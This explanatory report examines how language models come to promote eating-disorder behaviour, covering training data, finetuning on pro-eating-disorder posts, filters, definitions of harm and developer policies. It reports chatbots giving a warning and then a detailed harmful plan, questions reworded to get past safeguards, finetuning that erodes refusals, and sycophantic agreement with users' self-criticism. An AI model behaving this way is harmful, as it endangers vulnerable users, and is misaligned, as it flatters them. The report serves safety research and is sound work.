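# Language models and content that promotes harmful health behaviour: how it arises and what safeguards prevent

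## How language models come to promote unhealthy behaviour

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, computer programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. People ask these chatbots about food, exercise and weight, and some of the answers encourage behaviour that damages health. The problem also arises with self-harm, substance use and medical advice, but researchers have studied it most closely for eating disorders, which include anorexia nervosa, bulimia nervosa, binge eating disorder and related conditions in which distress about food and the body dominates a person's life. *Social Dynamics of Online Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Lerman, Karnati and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of people affected in the United States at 24 million, with more than 10,000 deaths a year.

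### One question, from training data to answer

People probably ask chatbots very often how to lose weight quickly. The reply depends on choices the developer made long before they asked.

The earliest of those choices come during data curation, when a developer decides what to keep, remove, rewrite or add in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. Many pages in the collection discuss quick weight loss, including hospital leaflets, magazine tips and forum threads whose members urge each other to eat less and less. The model learns from whichever of these pages the developer keeps.

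The next stage is pretraining, in which the model predicts each next word of the text. After each batch of predictions, a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the predictions more accurate. Over weeks or months, the model picks up grammar, facts and the styles of particular kinds of writer. Nothing in the procedure separates good advice from bad. A model that has only been pretrained treats the weight-loss question as the start of a document and continues it in a way that the web might have, which could resemble either the leaflet or the forum thread.

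Finetuning turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. The developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions with good answers, and often adds a round in which human ratings reward some answers and penalise others. The model now replies to a plain health question, probably with sensible advice about regular meals, exercise and seeing a doctor. This stage also includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. It should still answer the plain question, but refuse to help someone starve themselves or hide an illness from their family. The people who write the training examples have to judge which borderline requests the model should decline.

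Many developers put a content filter around a deployed chatbot. The filter is a separate classifier that checks users' messages, the model's replies, or both. If it flags an exchange, the user may see a helpline number instead of the model's reply.

Suppose 1,000 messages about dieting reach such a filter and 50 of them are harmful. The filter flags 40 of those 50 and, by mistake, 19 of the 950 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful messages it catches, is 80%, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags, is 2%. Because harmless messages are so much more common, almost a third of the messages it flags (19 of 59) are harmless. A stricter setting that caught some of the ten harmful messages it missed would probably turn away more people with ordinary questions.

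Each of these measures lets some harmful content through, so developers combine them. The second 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term defence-in-depth for combining safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release, so that a single failure does less damage.

### Pro-eating-disorder communities

Real threads like the one in the example appear in pro-eating-disorder communities, online groups whose members treat an eating disorder as a goal or a way of life rather than an illness. These communities have been growing since the early 1990s, according to *‘You Are Not Alone, We’ve Got You’*, and their sites typically have discussion boards, blogs, dieting tips and galleries of images meant to motivate extreme weight loss.

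People go to online eating disorder communities for company as well as tips. *The complexities and contradictions of online eating disorder content* (Khatwa, Rees and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 interview-based and similar studies of people aged 11 to 25 who had lived with eating disorders or disordered eating. In 11 of the studies, participants described feeling lonely or misunderstood offline, and they found online company less judgemental. They also constantly compared themselves with thinner or sicker members, and some felt that others were doing a better "job" of being ill. They learned how to conceal symptoms too. The review calls this a "double-edged sword". Nearly all the participants were female, so the studies provide little evidence about boys and men.

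Lerman and colleagues studied about 2.5 million Twitter posts from late 2022 and early 2023. In pro-eating-disorder posts, joy and other positive emotions were the most common. The researchers interpret this as a process like radicalisation, in which warmth and a shared identity keep people in a group that treats dangerous behaviour as normal. This interpretation is plausible, but they say they have no evidence that joining such conversations causes eating disorders or makes existing ones worse.

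The wider evidence on whether such content causes harm is weak. *Psychological Impact of Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Eating Disorder Websites on Adolescent Females* (Mento, Silvestri and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 studies and concluded that the sites do not cause eating disorders but can encourage them. Its abstract gives the sites "an important role in the etiology" of anorexia and bulimia, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, and the paper acknowledges that few empirical studies exist. There is even less evidence on chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) found a small literature on eating disorders, and most of the studies it reviewed across adolescent mental health measured participants only once. In one survey of 600 students in Pakistan, for example, those who saw more AI-generated content were less satisfied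 with their bodies. That could mean the content did harm, or that unhappy students sought it out.

Harmful sources can also be hard to label. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) takes test questions from a forum that it describes in one passage as a pro-anorexia community and in another as a place that offers support to people with eating disorders. Both descriptions may well be accurate. Excluding the whole forum from training data would then remove the supportive content too.

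### How the posts reach a training set

Much of the online talk that promotes eating disorders once took place in private forums and on specialist blogs. Social media made it far more accessible, and it now appears close to ordinary conversation about diet and fitness. Lerman and colleagues found that the two kinds of post shared hashtags so often that one of the researchers described them as "two clicks" apart (Lee, 2024, *How Online Echo Chambers Make Eating Disorders Worse*).

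Developers who train on web text take in a lot of user-generated content, which is text written by members of the public, such as public posts, and they can collect pro-eating-disorder content without looking for it. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) sorts web pages using a scheme with separate classes for discussion forums and comment sections, question-and-answer forums and personal blogs.

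*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to label 3 million web pages, a million each from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and from C4 and FineWeb, which are more heavily filtered. One category covered material that promotes self-inflicted harm, including pro-anorexia communities and pages that romanticise suicide or teach substance abuse. Such pages made up 0.9% of the Common Crawl sample, 0.4% of C4 and 1.6% of FineWeb. Filtering had therefore not reliably reduced the share, perhaps because the keyword lists used for C4 and FineWeb target hateful and sexual language, and a post about not eating contains little of either.

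These percentages are rough. Extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts together account for 91% of the harmful pages in the category, but Mendu and colleagues do not separate the two. On a hand-labelled test set with only 12 pages of this kind, their labelling method found ten (83% recall) but also wrongly flagged about seven others (59% precision). A cautious reading is that around one page in a hundred promotes some form of self-inflicted harm, which is still a lot of text in a collection of billions of pages, and that an unknown part of this concerns eating disorders.

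A model can learn to promote unhealthy behaviour during finetuning as well as pretraining. Someone might finetune an existing model on posts from a community that encourages such behaviour, having collected them either deliberately or along with other forum text.

### Three routes to a harmful answer

It helps to keep three mechanisms apart, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

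One way language models come to promote unhealthy behaviour is by imitating harmful posts they have learned from. Mendu and colleagues tested six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families, all older than today's models, that had only been pretrained. They gave each model the opening of a passage from the web and had it continue the text. For self-inflicted harm, about 15% of the passages became harmful when the opening was harmless, and about 72% were harmful when the opening already was. The higher figure is somewhat exaggerated because the opening and continuation were labelled together, so a harmful opening could be enough to make the whole passage count as harmful. Finetuning on a single community's posts makes the imitation much narrower. Chu, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* that a model finetuned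 this way writes in that community's voice. If someone asks such a model about weight loss, the reply may read like a member's post.

Finetuning can also weaken a model's safety training. Refusals depend on the same weights as the rest of the model's behaviour, and finetuning changes those weights to fit the new examples. If none of those examples includes a refusal, nothing in them reinforces refusing. The model may then keep an assistant's polite tone but comply with a request it would previously have declined, perhaps on a subject that the finetuning data never mentioned. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, because anyone with the skill can retrain the published weights and the original developer cannot withdraw copies that have already been downloaded.

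Even without bad data or damage, a normally trained model can also promote unhealthy behaviour by giving ordinary advice to someone for whom it is dangerous. Suggesting regular exercise and smaller portions may be reasonable for most people who want to lose weight, but it can encourage disordered eating in a person with anorexia. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) points out that even a neutral question about healthy eating can lead to a reply that worsens an intrusive preoccupation with food. Tessa, a charity's wellness chatbot, failed in roughly this way in 2023.

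A language model often has little evidence that a user is at risk. Wang and colleagues note that people with eating disorders may see their behaviour as progress towards a personal goal rather than as a symptom, so they have no reason to mention an illness when they ask for help. Their messages may instead show implicit vulnerability, meaning signs of risk such as guilt after eating or a community's slang. Wang and colleagues gave 97 forum questions to three recent open-weight models (Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6), sometimes alone and sometimes with a short invented profile of the user. High-risk answers were about twice as common when the question came alone. Explicit signs of an eating disorder in the profile raised safety scores by 10 to 14 points. A model judge, meaning a language model that grades answers against a written standard, did the scoring, so the exact figures deserve some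 caution. Still, these models seem able to give safer answers but often fail to detect when these are needed.

More refusals would not fix this. A chatbot that refused every question about food or exercise would deny useful guidance to most of the people asking and treat an everyday concern as a sign of illness. Better data curation would not fix it either, since the advice may be sound in its original context.

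### An early count

In June 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that lobbies for regulation of technology companies, tested how often three popular chatbots produced harmful material about eating disorders. Its researchers wrote 20 prompts, based on research and on what they had seen in eating disorder forums, and gave them to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Snapchat's My AI. They judged 14 of the 60 answers (23%) harmful. Bard produced ten of these, ChatGPT four and My AI none.

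The group's headline figure of 41%, which readers can easily mistake for a rate for chatbots alone, covers 180 prompts. Sixty were plain questions to chatbots, 60 were the same questions reworded to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and 60 were requests to image generators. The reworded questions drew 40 harmful answers and the image requests drew 19. For a person who types a direct question into a chatbot, the relevant figure is the 23% rate for the plain questions. Most of these asked openly for something dangerous, however, so the test hardly covers ordinary questions from vulnerable people. It also used only 20 plain questions per chatbot, which is very few. The group published no standard for what counted as harmful, so outsiders can judge only by the sample answers, some of which would fail any reasonable standard.

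Of the harmful text answers, 94% warned that the content might be dangerous and suggested seeking medical help. In this pattern, called partial refusal, the answer opens like a refusal but then gives the risky advice. Counting every answer with a warning as safe would therefore have missed nearly all of these harmful answers. This finding has held up better than the percentages.

The companies have since replaced the systems in that test, so its figures describe only the 2023 versions. The same group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested ChatGPT again for *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025). Researchers posed as three 13-year-olds, wrote 60 prompts on self-harm, eating disorders and substance use, and ran each one 20 times through OpenAI's interface for software developers. They classed 53% of the 1,200 answers as harmful. The two tests don't show that ChatGPT got worse,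 because they used different prompts, topics and ways of reaching the model. Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then a detailed, personalised plan, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). Newer models have also superseded the one tested, ChatGPT-4o.

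## Deciding what counts as promoting harmful behaviour

The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted harmful answers without publishing a standard. A developer without a written definition of harm has a similar problem, because different people remove posts from the training data, write the refusals, label examples for the content filter and grade the finished model. If each of them has a different idea of harm, the test will measure something other than what the filter catches.

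It is unclear whether "content that promotes eating disorders" includes a chart of healthy weights or a novel whose narrator has anorexia. A usable definition settles such cases before labelling starts. It also specifies whether the label applies to a text alone or to the whole exchange in which the text appears.

### Seven kinds of risk

In *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates with expertise in eating disorders about which uses of AI worried them. They sorted the concerns into seven categories and sent the experts a draft for comment.

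The clearest category is encouraging disordered behaviours, which means approving of something plainly harmful or giving practical help with it. For example, a chatbot might congratulate a user on her willpower when she writes that she has skipped lunch again. Supporting symptom concealment, such as by suggesting excuses for missing family meals, is nearly as clear. But Savannah Erwin, one of the experts, described a version that can't be detected from the wording of a request. A teenager who wants to avoid showing warning signs can ask what they are in the same words as a parent who wants to look for them.

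"Thinspiration" is material that inspires or pressures people to pursue an idealised body. The experts thought images were especially powerful, but text can also be thinspiration. For example, an admiring account of how little a fictional model eats in a day would count.

Reinforcing negative self-beliefs is harder to spot. For example, a user might complain that she has less discipline than her friends, and the chatbot might sympathetically agree and help her list her failings. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. The damage may build up over many turns, even if no single reply looks bad.

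An answer can also promote excessive focus on the body. A relaxation exercise that asks users to notice how their stomach feels would suit most people, but Brittany Matheson of Stanford University had to warn the developers of a digital tool against such prompts. Another category of harmful content is narrow views of who has an eating disorder. If every character with an eating disorder in a chatbot's stories is a thin, white teenage girl, a middle-aged man may be slower to recognise his own symptoms. Sharon Maxwell, an educator and activist, told the researchers that advice to lose weight had contributed to her going undiagnosed for 19 years.

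Generalized advice on diet and health is the broadest category and the most awkward for a developer. It includes even telling a stranger the standard range of healthy weights. To show how much depends on the person, Matheson gave the example of a doughnut, which is a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but could be the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. Other experts added that people with anorexia may turn general guidance into rigid rules.

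The categories overlap, as Winecoff and Klyman acknowledge, and one conversation can drift from general advice into encouragement. They did not measure how often chatbots produce such content, and they interviewed no one for their lived experience of an eating disorder. Some of the experts knew little about AI and reasoned from what they knew of social media. The taxonomy is therefore a good guide to what specialists think could do harm, but weak evidence of how much harm occurs.

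Some evidence suggests that the subtler categories occur in practice. In *Generative AI for eating disorders*, Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) had earlier versions of GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral reply to posts from eating disorder communities on Reddit. Clinicians then read 100 of the replies and found some harmful ones from every model. They identified possible reinforcement of disordered behaviour, a bias towards weight loss and health advice that ignored the writer's situation. The AI replies were also generally more polite than those of human members, so a polite tone does not indicate that a reply is safe.

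### A narrower definition

Chu and colleagues only had to label social media posts. They defined harm as promoting or glorifying unhealthy dieting and body objectification, which means treating bodies as objects to judge. They sorted harmful posts into three classes, which were body image objectification, relationship to food and exercise, and self-disclosure. Presumably, a post that praises a celebrity only for being tiny would belong in the first class, a boast about skipping lunch in the second, and a post whose writer proudly describes being ill in the third.

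This definition covers much of what Winecoff and Klyman call encouragement and thinspiration. It excludes ordinary health advice, the relaxation exercise and the stereotyped story because none of them glorifies anything.

Chu and colleagues also rightly kept harm separate from toxicity, the hostile language that many existing classifiers detect. Of the six communities they studied, the one that attacked pro-eating-disorder content had the most toxic posts. A developer who used toxicity as a measure of harm would therefore remove the critics' posts first.

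### How far two experts agreed

Two annotators with expertise in eating disorders used this definition to decide whether each of 360 posts was harmful and, if so, which class it belonged to. A third of the posts were real, and language models had written the rest.

The obvious way to check such labels is to count how often the two people agree, but that flatters them. When most posts are harmless, two people who labelled at random would still agree much of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

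κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of posts on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators, Ruth and Joe, label 100 posts. Each labels 20 posts harmful, but only 11 posts get that label from both. They also agree that 71 posts are harmless, so pₒ is fairly high, at 0.82. By chance they would both say "harmful" for 4% of posts (0.2 × 0.2) and "harmless" for 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.44.

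Chu and colleagues report agreement between two annotators as a kappa of 0.453 on whether a post was harmful and 0.617 on its class. On a commonly used scale, the first is moderate and the second just about substantial. The annotators agreed on a class of harm for only 41 of the 360 posts. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers give a kappa range of 0.384 to 0.519, which does not include 0.617, so the exact values are best treated as approximate.

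The annotators seem to have found it easier to say what kind of harm a post contained than whether it was harmful at all. Chu and colleagues explain that they were still working out some of the categories, and that posts that look benign can subtly make harmful behaviour seem normal or contain details that upset vulnerable readers. More training for the annotators might help with the unsettled categories, but would probably help less with ambiguous posts.

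Disagreement this large affects any model trained on the labels. A filter trained only on Ruth's labels learns her threshold. If her labels are treated as correct and Joe is scored as if he were the filter, he catches 11 of her 20 harmful posts (a recall of 55%) and wrongly flags 9 of her 80 harmless ones (a false-positive rate of about 11%). Few developers would accept a filter with those results, yet Joe is an expert too. A filter's poor score may therefore reflect an unsettled definition of harm as much as a weak classifier, and a near-perfect score may mean only that the filter reproduces one person's judgments.

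The developer also has to decide what to do with the 18 posts that only Ruth or only Joe flagged. Dropping them from a huge training set does little harm unless many of them are supportive, but blocking 18 doubtful messages from real people does more. It makes sense to record the disagreement, which a majority vote would discard, and to set a separate threshold for each later step.

### One question from three people

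Both definitions above are hard to apply when different people use the same words. For example, Maya, Ellen and Tom might each ask a chatbot, "How can I lose some weight before the summer?"

Maya, Ellen and Tom each ask a chatbot how to lose weight. Maya gives no other details. Ellen says that she feels guilty whenever she eats and would rather her parents didn't know she was dieting. Tom mentions that he is a year into recovery from anorexia and his old clothes no longer fit. The chatbot gives all three the same reply, which recommends smaller portions and more walking.

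An annotator who saw only the reply and used the definition from Chu and colleagues would mark it harmless each time, because it doesn't glorify anything. That label is probably right for Maya, since nothing in her message suggests a risk. The chatbot might add a caveat for readers with a history of eating problems, although Winecoff and Klyman warn that people with eating disorders may not read such caveats as developers intend.

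Ellen has not named an illness, but guilt and secrecy are signs of implicit vulnerability. The same reply now encourages her to restrict what she eats. A better reply would address her guilt. Erwin described clinicians doing something similar. When a patient disputes how much food she needs, they respond to the uncertainty behind the question instead of arguing about numbers.

Tom has told the chatbot that he is recovering from anorexia, so his weight gain may be part of his recovery, and advice to reverse it could undo his treatment. A refusal would also serve him badly, because he may need to hear that outgrowing old clothes is common in recovery and that his treatment team can help him with how it feels. That answer would discuss weight and anorexia at some length, so a crude keyword rule would flag it, yet the same rule would pass the reply that put Ellen at risk.

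So annotators need to label the whole exchange: the question, the reply and whatever the chatbot knew about the user. The definition should list which signs of illness count and how strong they must be. Otherwise annotators will disagree about whether Ellen's message shows an illness or a teenager's wish for privacy.

### The hard borders

Recovery stories often describe the illness to explain how the writer recovered. Social media companies have removed many of these stories along with harmful posts, and Winecoff and Klyman cite research in which the people affected felt a loss of community and a sense of erasure. A recovery story also resembles the posts in Chu and colleagues' self-disclosure class, since both are self-disclosure. Only the earlier judgement about whether a post is harmful keeps the story out of that class, and that was the judgement on which their annotators agreed less.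 It may help to ask separately whether the text presents the illness as something to achieve and whether it contains details that a reader could copy. A sincere recovery story can pass the first test and fail the second, in which case an editor could remove the details and keep the story.

Harm reduction means making a dangerous behaviour less dangerous for someone who is not ready or able to stop, for example by telling a heavy drinker not to quit suddenly without medical help. Erin McAweeney, who studied online communities at the research company Graphika, told Winecoff and Klyman that removing everything about eating disorders would also remove important harm reduction content. Such advice accepts that the behaviour will continue for now, so a rule against "facilitating" the behaviour could forbid the advice if read literally. A definition could allow information that lowers the danger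 for people already engaged in the behaviour and doesn't help anyone start. Clinicians should write the definition's examples, because a layperson will often misjudge which information lowers the danger and which helps people start.

News and fiction are easier to judge in principle. A journalist who describes pro-eating-disorder communities, as reporting on them requires, is not promoting harmful behaviour, and neither is a novelist who gives a character beliefs that the book does not share. Readers can still follow instructions that appear in an article or a novel, though, so the exception should cover the subject and the character's point of view, but not practical detail.

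Some people need to lose weight for medical reasons, and their doctors help them do it. The experts whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed disagreed about whether weight-loss advice is ever more helpful than harmful, and developers must choose a rule before they agree. Developers also cannot assume that weight-loss advice is safe for anyone who is heavy, since people who are not thin can have severe restrictive eating disorders. The more defensible rule is to allow moderate advice that follows medical guidance until signs like Ellen's appear.

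### Where Anthropic and OpenAI draw the line

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets out what customers may do with its models, not how a model should answer Ellen. It has three relevant prohibitions. Users may not promote, facilitate or glamorise suicide or self-harm, which includes seeking instructions for hiding it. They may not promote or facilitate eating disorders. They also may not create or share content that promotes a harmful ideal of body weight or shape, for example by ranking people's bodies or presenting weight as a measure of someone's worth. This last rule covers much of thinspiration and negative comparison.

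In an earlier version, Anthropic had listed disordered eating as a form of self-harm. Separating the two is an improvement because, as Winecoff and Klyman point out, it is hard to tell how well safeguards work for eating disorders when they are grouped under self-harm.

The three prohibitions include no explicit exception for recovery stories, news or fiction, although Anthropic's rule on impersonation does exempt fiction. Anyone applying them has to infer exceptions from words such as "promote", and the word "facilitate" makes it somewhat unclear whether harm reduction is allowed. Ordinary health information is more clearly allowed. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review medical recommendations to individuals, but not general education about nutrition and exercise. Maya's answer could require review or be exempt, depending on how personal it became.

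OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, uses self-harm instructions as an example of the harm a model can cause by simply doing as it is told. The model should follow instructions except in specific categories that call for refusal or for safe completion, an answer that helps as far as is safe and withholds the harmful part. An early 2025 edition had "Do not encourage self-harm" as a separate rule, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI also asks for extra care with body image and disordered eating when users are under 18, so a teenager and an adult may get different answers to the same question.

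In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including harm minimisation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The revision adds guidance on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That guidance could help a model tell Maya from Ellen. The change may be modest in other respects. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in practice.

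### Broad or narrow

The best argument for a broad definition is that a narrow one can make a model look safer than it is. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds tests for AI systems, included eating disorders in its first safety benchmark but excluded dieting advice and negative body image, which Winecoff and Klyman note are well-documented risk factors. A model could do well on such a test and still give Ellen her diet plan. The replies that worried clinicians in Yim and colleagues' study included overgeneralised health advice, which a narrow definition would miss.

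Under a broad definition, though, nearly any conversation about food, exercise or appearance could fall into one of the seven categories. Winecoff and Klyman illustrate generalised advice with an answer from Anthropic's Claude that explained body mass index and included a caveat. They say only that it could reinforce generalised notions of health, which is fair, but a filter that blocked such answers would be useless to most people. Annotators would probably also agree less often on the broad categories than on the narrow definition, where agreement was only moderate.

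Developers can use different thresholds for different kinds of content. A workable definition could start by counting text as harmful, whoever is asking, if it presents an eating disorder as a goal, encourages the behaviour that sustains it, gives practical help with that behaviour or helps someone hide it. Harm reduction would need its own written exception. Ordinary advice about diet, exercise and the body would count as harmful only when the conversation shows specified signs of risk. Developers would measure stereotypes and slow reinforcement of self-criticism when testing a model, but wouldn't block them automatically, because a single message rarely shows them.

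Each part of the definition needs written examples of exchanges that meet it and exchanges that don't, including the ones the annotators disagreed on. Two people who did not write the definition should then use it to label a fresh set of exchanges. If their kappa on whether an exchange is harmful is still around 0.45, the developer should revise the wording before training a filter on their labels.

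## What a model learns from finetuning on community posts

Chu and colleagues wrote their narrow definition of harm to judge the output of language models they had finetuned. They trained six models, each on posts from a different online community concerned with dieting, weight or body image, including one pro-eating-disorder community. Their study is probably the most direct evidence of what a model learns from such text, but it is much more informative about imitation than about what would happen to a person who asked one of these models for help.

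### Why a post teaches attitude as well as style

In their finetuning examples, Chu and colleagues used real posts, word for word, as the target answers to instructions such as "What would you tweet?" As in pretraining, the training algorithm makes each word of the target more probable. The quantity it reduces is called the loss:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the instruction, yₜ is the t-th word of the post, and p is the probability the model assigns to that word given the instruction and the earlier words.

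Suppose a post reads "i just want to be thin". Before finetuning, the model might give "happy" a probability of 0.3 as the last word and "thin" only 0.02. "Thin" then adds −log 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss. If training raises its probability to 0.2, it adds only about 1.6. The lower-case "i" adds to the loss in the same way. The loss has no separate terms for spelling and values, so the model learns both.

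Members of a community share assumptions as well as slang, so thousands of their posts shift many of the same probabilities in the same direction, though a single post would hardly change anything. The plain instruction "What would you tweet?" also doesn't say who is tweeting, so nothing marks the post as somebody else's opinion, and the model learns to give it as the normal answer.

### Six communities, six models

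The researchers collected 2.6 million Twitter posts by 557,000 users from October 2022 to March 2023, using search terms related to eating disorders, dieting, weight loss and criticism of diet culture. They built a network that linked two users if one had retweeted the other, then used an algorithm to find clusters with more internal links than expected by chance. This method groups users by whose posts they retweet, regardless of how they describe themselves.

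For each of the 20 largest clusters, GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence summary of a sample of 200 posts. Chu and colleagues read the summaries, dropped the irrelevant clusters and merged the rest into six communities. The pro-eating-disorder community combined four clusters with about 85,000 users in total, including one in Spanish and one in Portuguese.

The researchers then kept only original posts and stripped out hashtags, links and emojis. They took up to 10,000 posts from each community, choosing those with the lowest perplexity, which are the ones that a language model trained on English tweets predicted best. This removes gibberish, but probably also posts heavy with slang or misspellings and most of the Spanish and Portuguese ones. The pro-eating-disorder model therefore learned from only about 1% of the posts in its clusters, and quite possibly from the more conventional ones.

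Each post was paired with one of 20 plain instructions. The training data also included 52,000 general examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, so that the models could still do other tasks. Community posts made up at most 16% of the examples, and only about 5% for the community that criticises pro-eating-disorder content, which supplied just 2,900 posts.

The researchers finetuned Llama-3, which Meta released in 2024 and which is much older than today's models. The paper doesn't specify the model's size or exact version, or whether it was only pretrained or had also been trained to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. A model that was only pretrained has no trained refusals for finetuning to remove, so without knowing which one the researchers used, we can't tell how finetuning affected the model's safety.

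### Finetuning compared with prompting

A prompt can also make a model imitate a group without training. For comparison, Chu and colleagues put 250 posts from a community into a prompt and asked an ordinary Llama-3 to write like a member. The finetuned and prompted models then wrote posts on 27 topics related to eating disorders, dieting and exercise.

An annotator who knew how people discuss eating disorders on social media looked at 300 pairs of posts, 50 for each community. In 248 pairs (83%), the annotator judged the finetuned model's post the better match for the community. The margin is far too large to be luck, but there was only one annotator, and another expert might have chosen differently. The annotator was told to consider slang, recurring themes, capitalisation and coherence, so the preference reflects style at least as much as attitude.

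The researchers also trained a classifier to identify which community a post came from. It was right for 74% of new real posts. On generated posts, its F1 score was 0.53 for the finetuned models and 0.40 for the prompted one. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Finetuning made the posts more recognisable, but the classifier still assigned many of them to the wrong community.

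A further test measured how far the generated posts were from real ones. Software turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a set of posts becomes a cloud of points. The Fréchet distance compares two such clouds by their centres (μ) and by how they spread out (Σ):

d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term grows as the centres of the two clouds move apart, and the second grows as their spreads become more different. Identical clouds have a distance of zero. The table lists the distances Chu and colleagues report, along with a weight-concern score from the questionnaire described below.

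| Community | Training posts | Distance from real posts, prompted | Distance from real posts, finetuned | Weight-concern score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-eating-disorder | 10,000 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 45.0 |
| Keto and diet | 10,000 | 1.19 | 0.50 | 33.3 |
| Weight-loss drugs | 10,000 | 0.90 | 1.99 | 16.7 |
| Body image | 3,300 | 1.25 | 0.74 | 15.0 |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 10,000 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 13.3 |
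| Critics of pro-eating-disorder content | 2,900 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 13.3 |

Finetuning brought the output closer to real posts in five communities, but in the weight-loss drug community it more than doubled the distance from real posts. The paper does not explain why. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Help Reveal Unhealthy Diet and Body Concerns* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2024), reports that the distance for the same community fell from 1.96 to 0.40. The two versions used different prompts, topics and comparison models, so the measure seems sensitive to details of the set-up.

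A model may have learned a community's voice even when the distance between its output and real text is large. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) finetuned a small IBM Granite model on 112 Reddit forums about urban well-being and tried several ways of sorting users into communities. When they sorted users by forum, a classifier could trace the output to its community most easily, with an F1 score of 0.26 where chance would give 0.10. But by a standard measure of overall similarity, this output was the least like real text of the five finetuned versions. Something similar could have happened with weight-loss drugs, but Chu and colleagues report their classifier's results only for all six communities together, so there's no way to check.

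The comparison also somewhat favoured finetuning. The prompt included 250 posts, each cut off after about a dozen words, while a finetuned model learned from thousands of whole posts. In Chu and colleagues' earlier version, the prompt contained only the community's name and a short description, and the annotator preferred the finetuned model in 274 of the 300 pairs. A newer model with a longer prompt might well narrow the gap further.

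Prompting may be good enough for someone who wants to do harm. *Food Noise & False Safety* cites press reports that Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, hosted pro-anorexia chatbots aimed at young users. Their creators presumably only wrote character descriptions.

### Extrapolation or copying

A finetuned model could do well on all these tests by repeating the posts it was trained on. Chu and colleagues give two reasons to think their model did not do so.

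The researchers conclude that the models extrapolate, predicting what members would say about subjects they had not seen members discuss, for two reasons. First, very few training posts named the topics the models had to write about. At most 33 of the 10,000 posts in the pro-eating-disorder set mentioned any of the 27 topics by name, and none in the healthy-lifestyle set did. The researchers explain that people usually put these words in hashtags, which had been removed from the training posts. Second, the researchers removed near copies by discarding any generated post that scored above 0.7 against a training post on ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

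The filter rules out near-verbatim copying in the remaining posts, but it would let loose paraphrases through. The paper doesn't report how many posts the filter removed.

The keyword count is limited evidence that a topic was absent from the finetuning data, because a post can be about a topic without naming it. One sample post in the paper jokes about dodging a family's question about dinner. It is plainly about avoiding food but contains none of the 27 topic names. The finetuning data may therefore have contained the ideas without the words. Llama-3's pretraining data also almost certainly included the words. Some of the counts are hard to believe, too. None of the 10,000 posts from the weight-loss-drugs community names either of the two drugs on the topic list, although GPT-4's summary describes one of them as the community's main subject. The names might have been in deleted hashtags,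 or the perplexity filter might have favoured posts about other subjects, such as the diet pills advertised in one sample training post from that community.

The more modest reading is that finetuning trained the models to express an attitude, which they applied to subjects already covered in pretraining. Even this is a safety concern, because a model trained this way could write approvingly about a dangerous practice that none of its finetuning posts mention.

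The sample outputs in the paper fit this reading. When asked about anorexia, the finetuned pro-eating-disorder model produced a post in the voice of someone who had to lose weight before seeing a doctor. The post uses no slang and doesn't name the illness, but the attitude is clear. The prompted model's post on the same topic is a joke based on community slang. On another topic, the prompted model produced a post whose first 15 words match those of a real post from the body image community. In that example, prompting led to more copying than finetuning did. These examples only illustrate the point, because the researchers selected them.

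### Giving a questionnaire to a community

Chu and colleagues finetuned models on community posts to find communities whose members might be at risk. Screening the members one by one would be impractical and perhaps unethical, so the researchers treated each model as a stand-in for its community and gave it questions from an established screening questionnaire for eating disorders. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers kept the most common answer.

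The weight-concern score is the average of a model's answers to five multiple-choice questions, each converted to a number from 0 (least concerned) to 100 (most concerned). The questions cover worry about weight and shape, fear of gaining weight, the most recent diet, the importance of weight compared with other things in life, and feeling fat. The pro-eating-disorder model scored 25, 50, 33.3, 66.7 and 50, which averages 45.0. The critics' model scored 0, 50, 16.7, 0 and 0, which averages 13.3.

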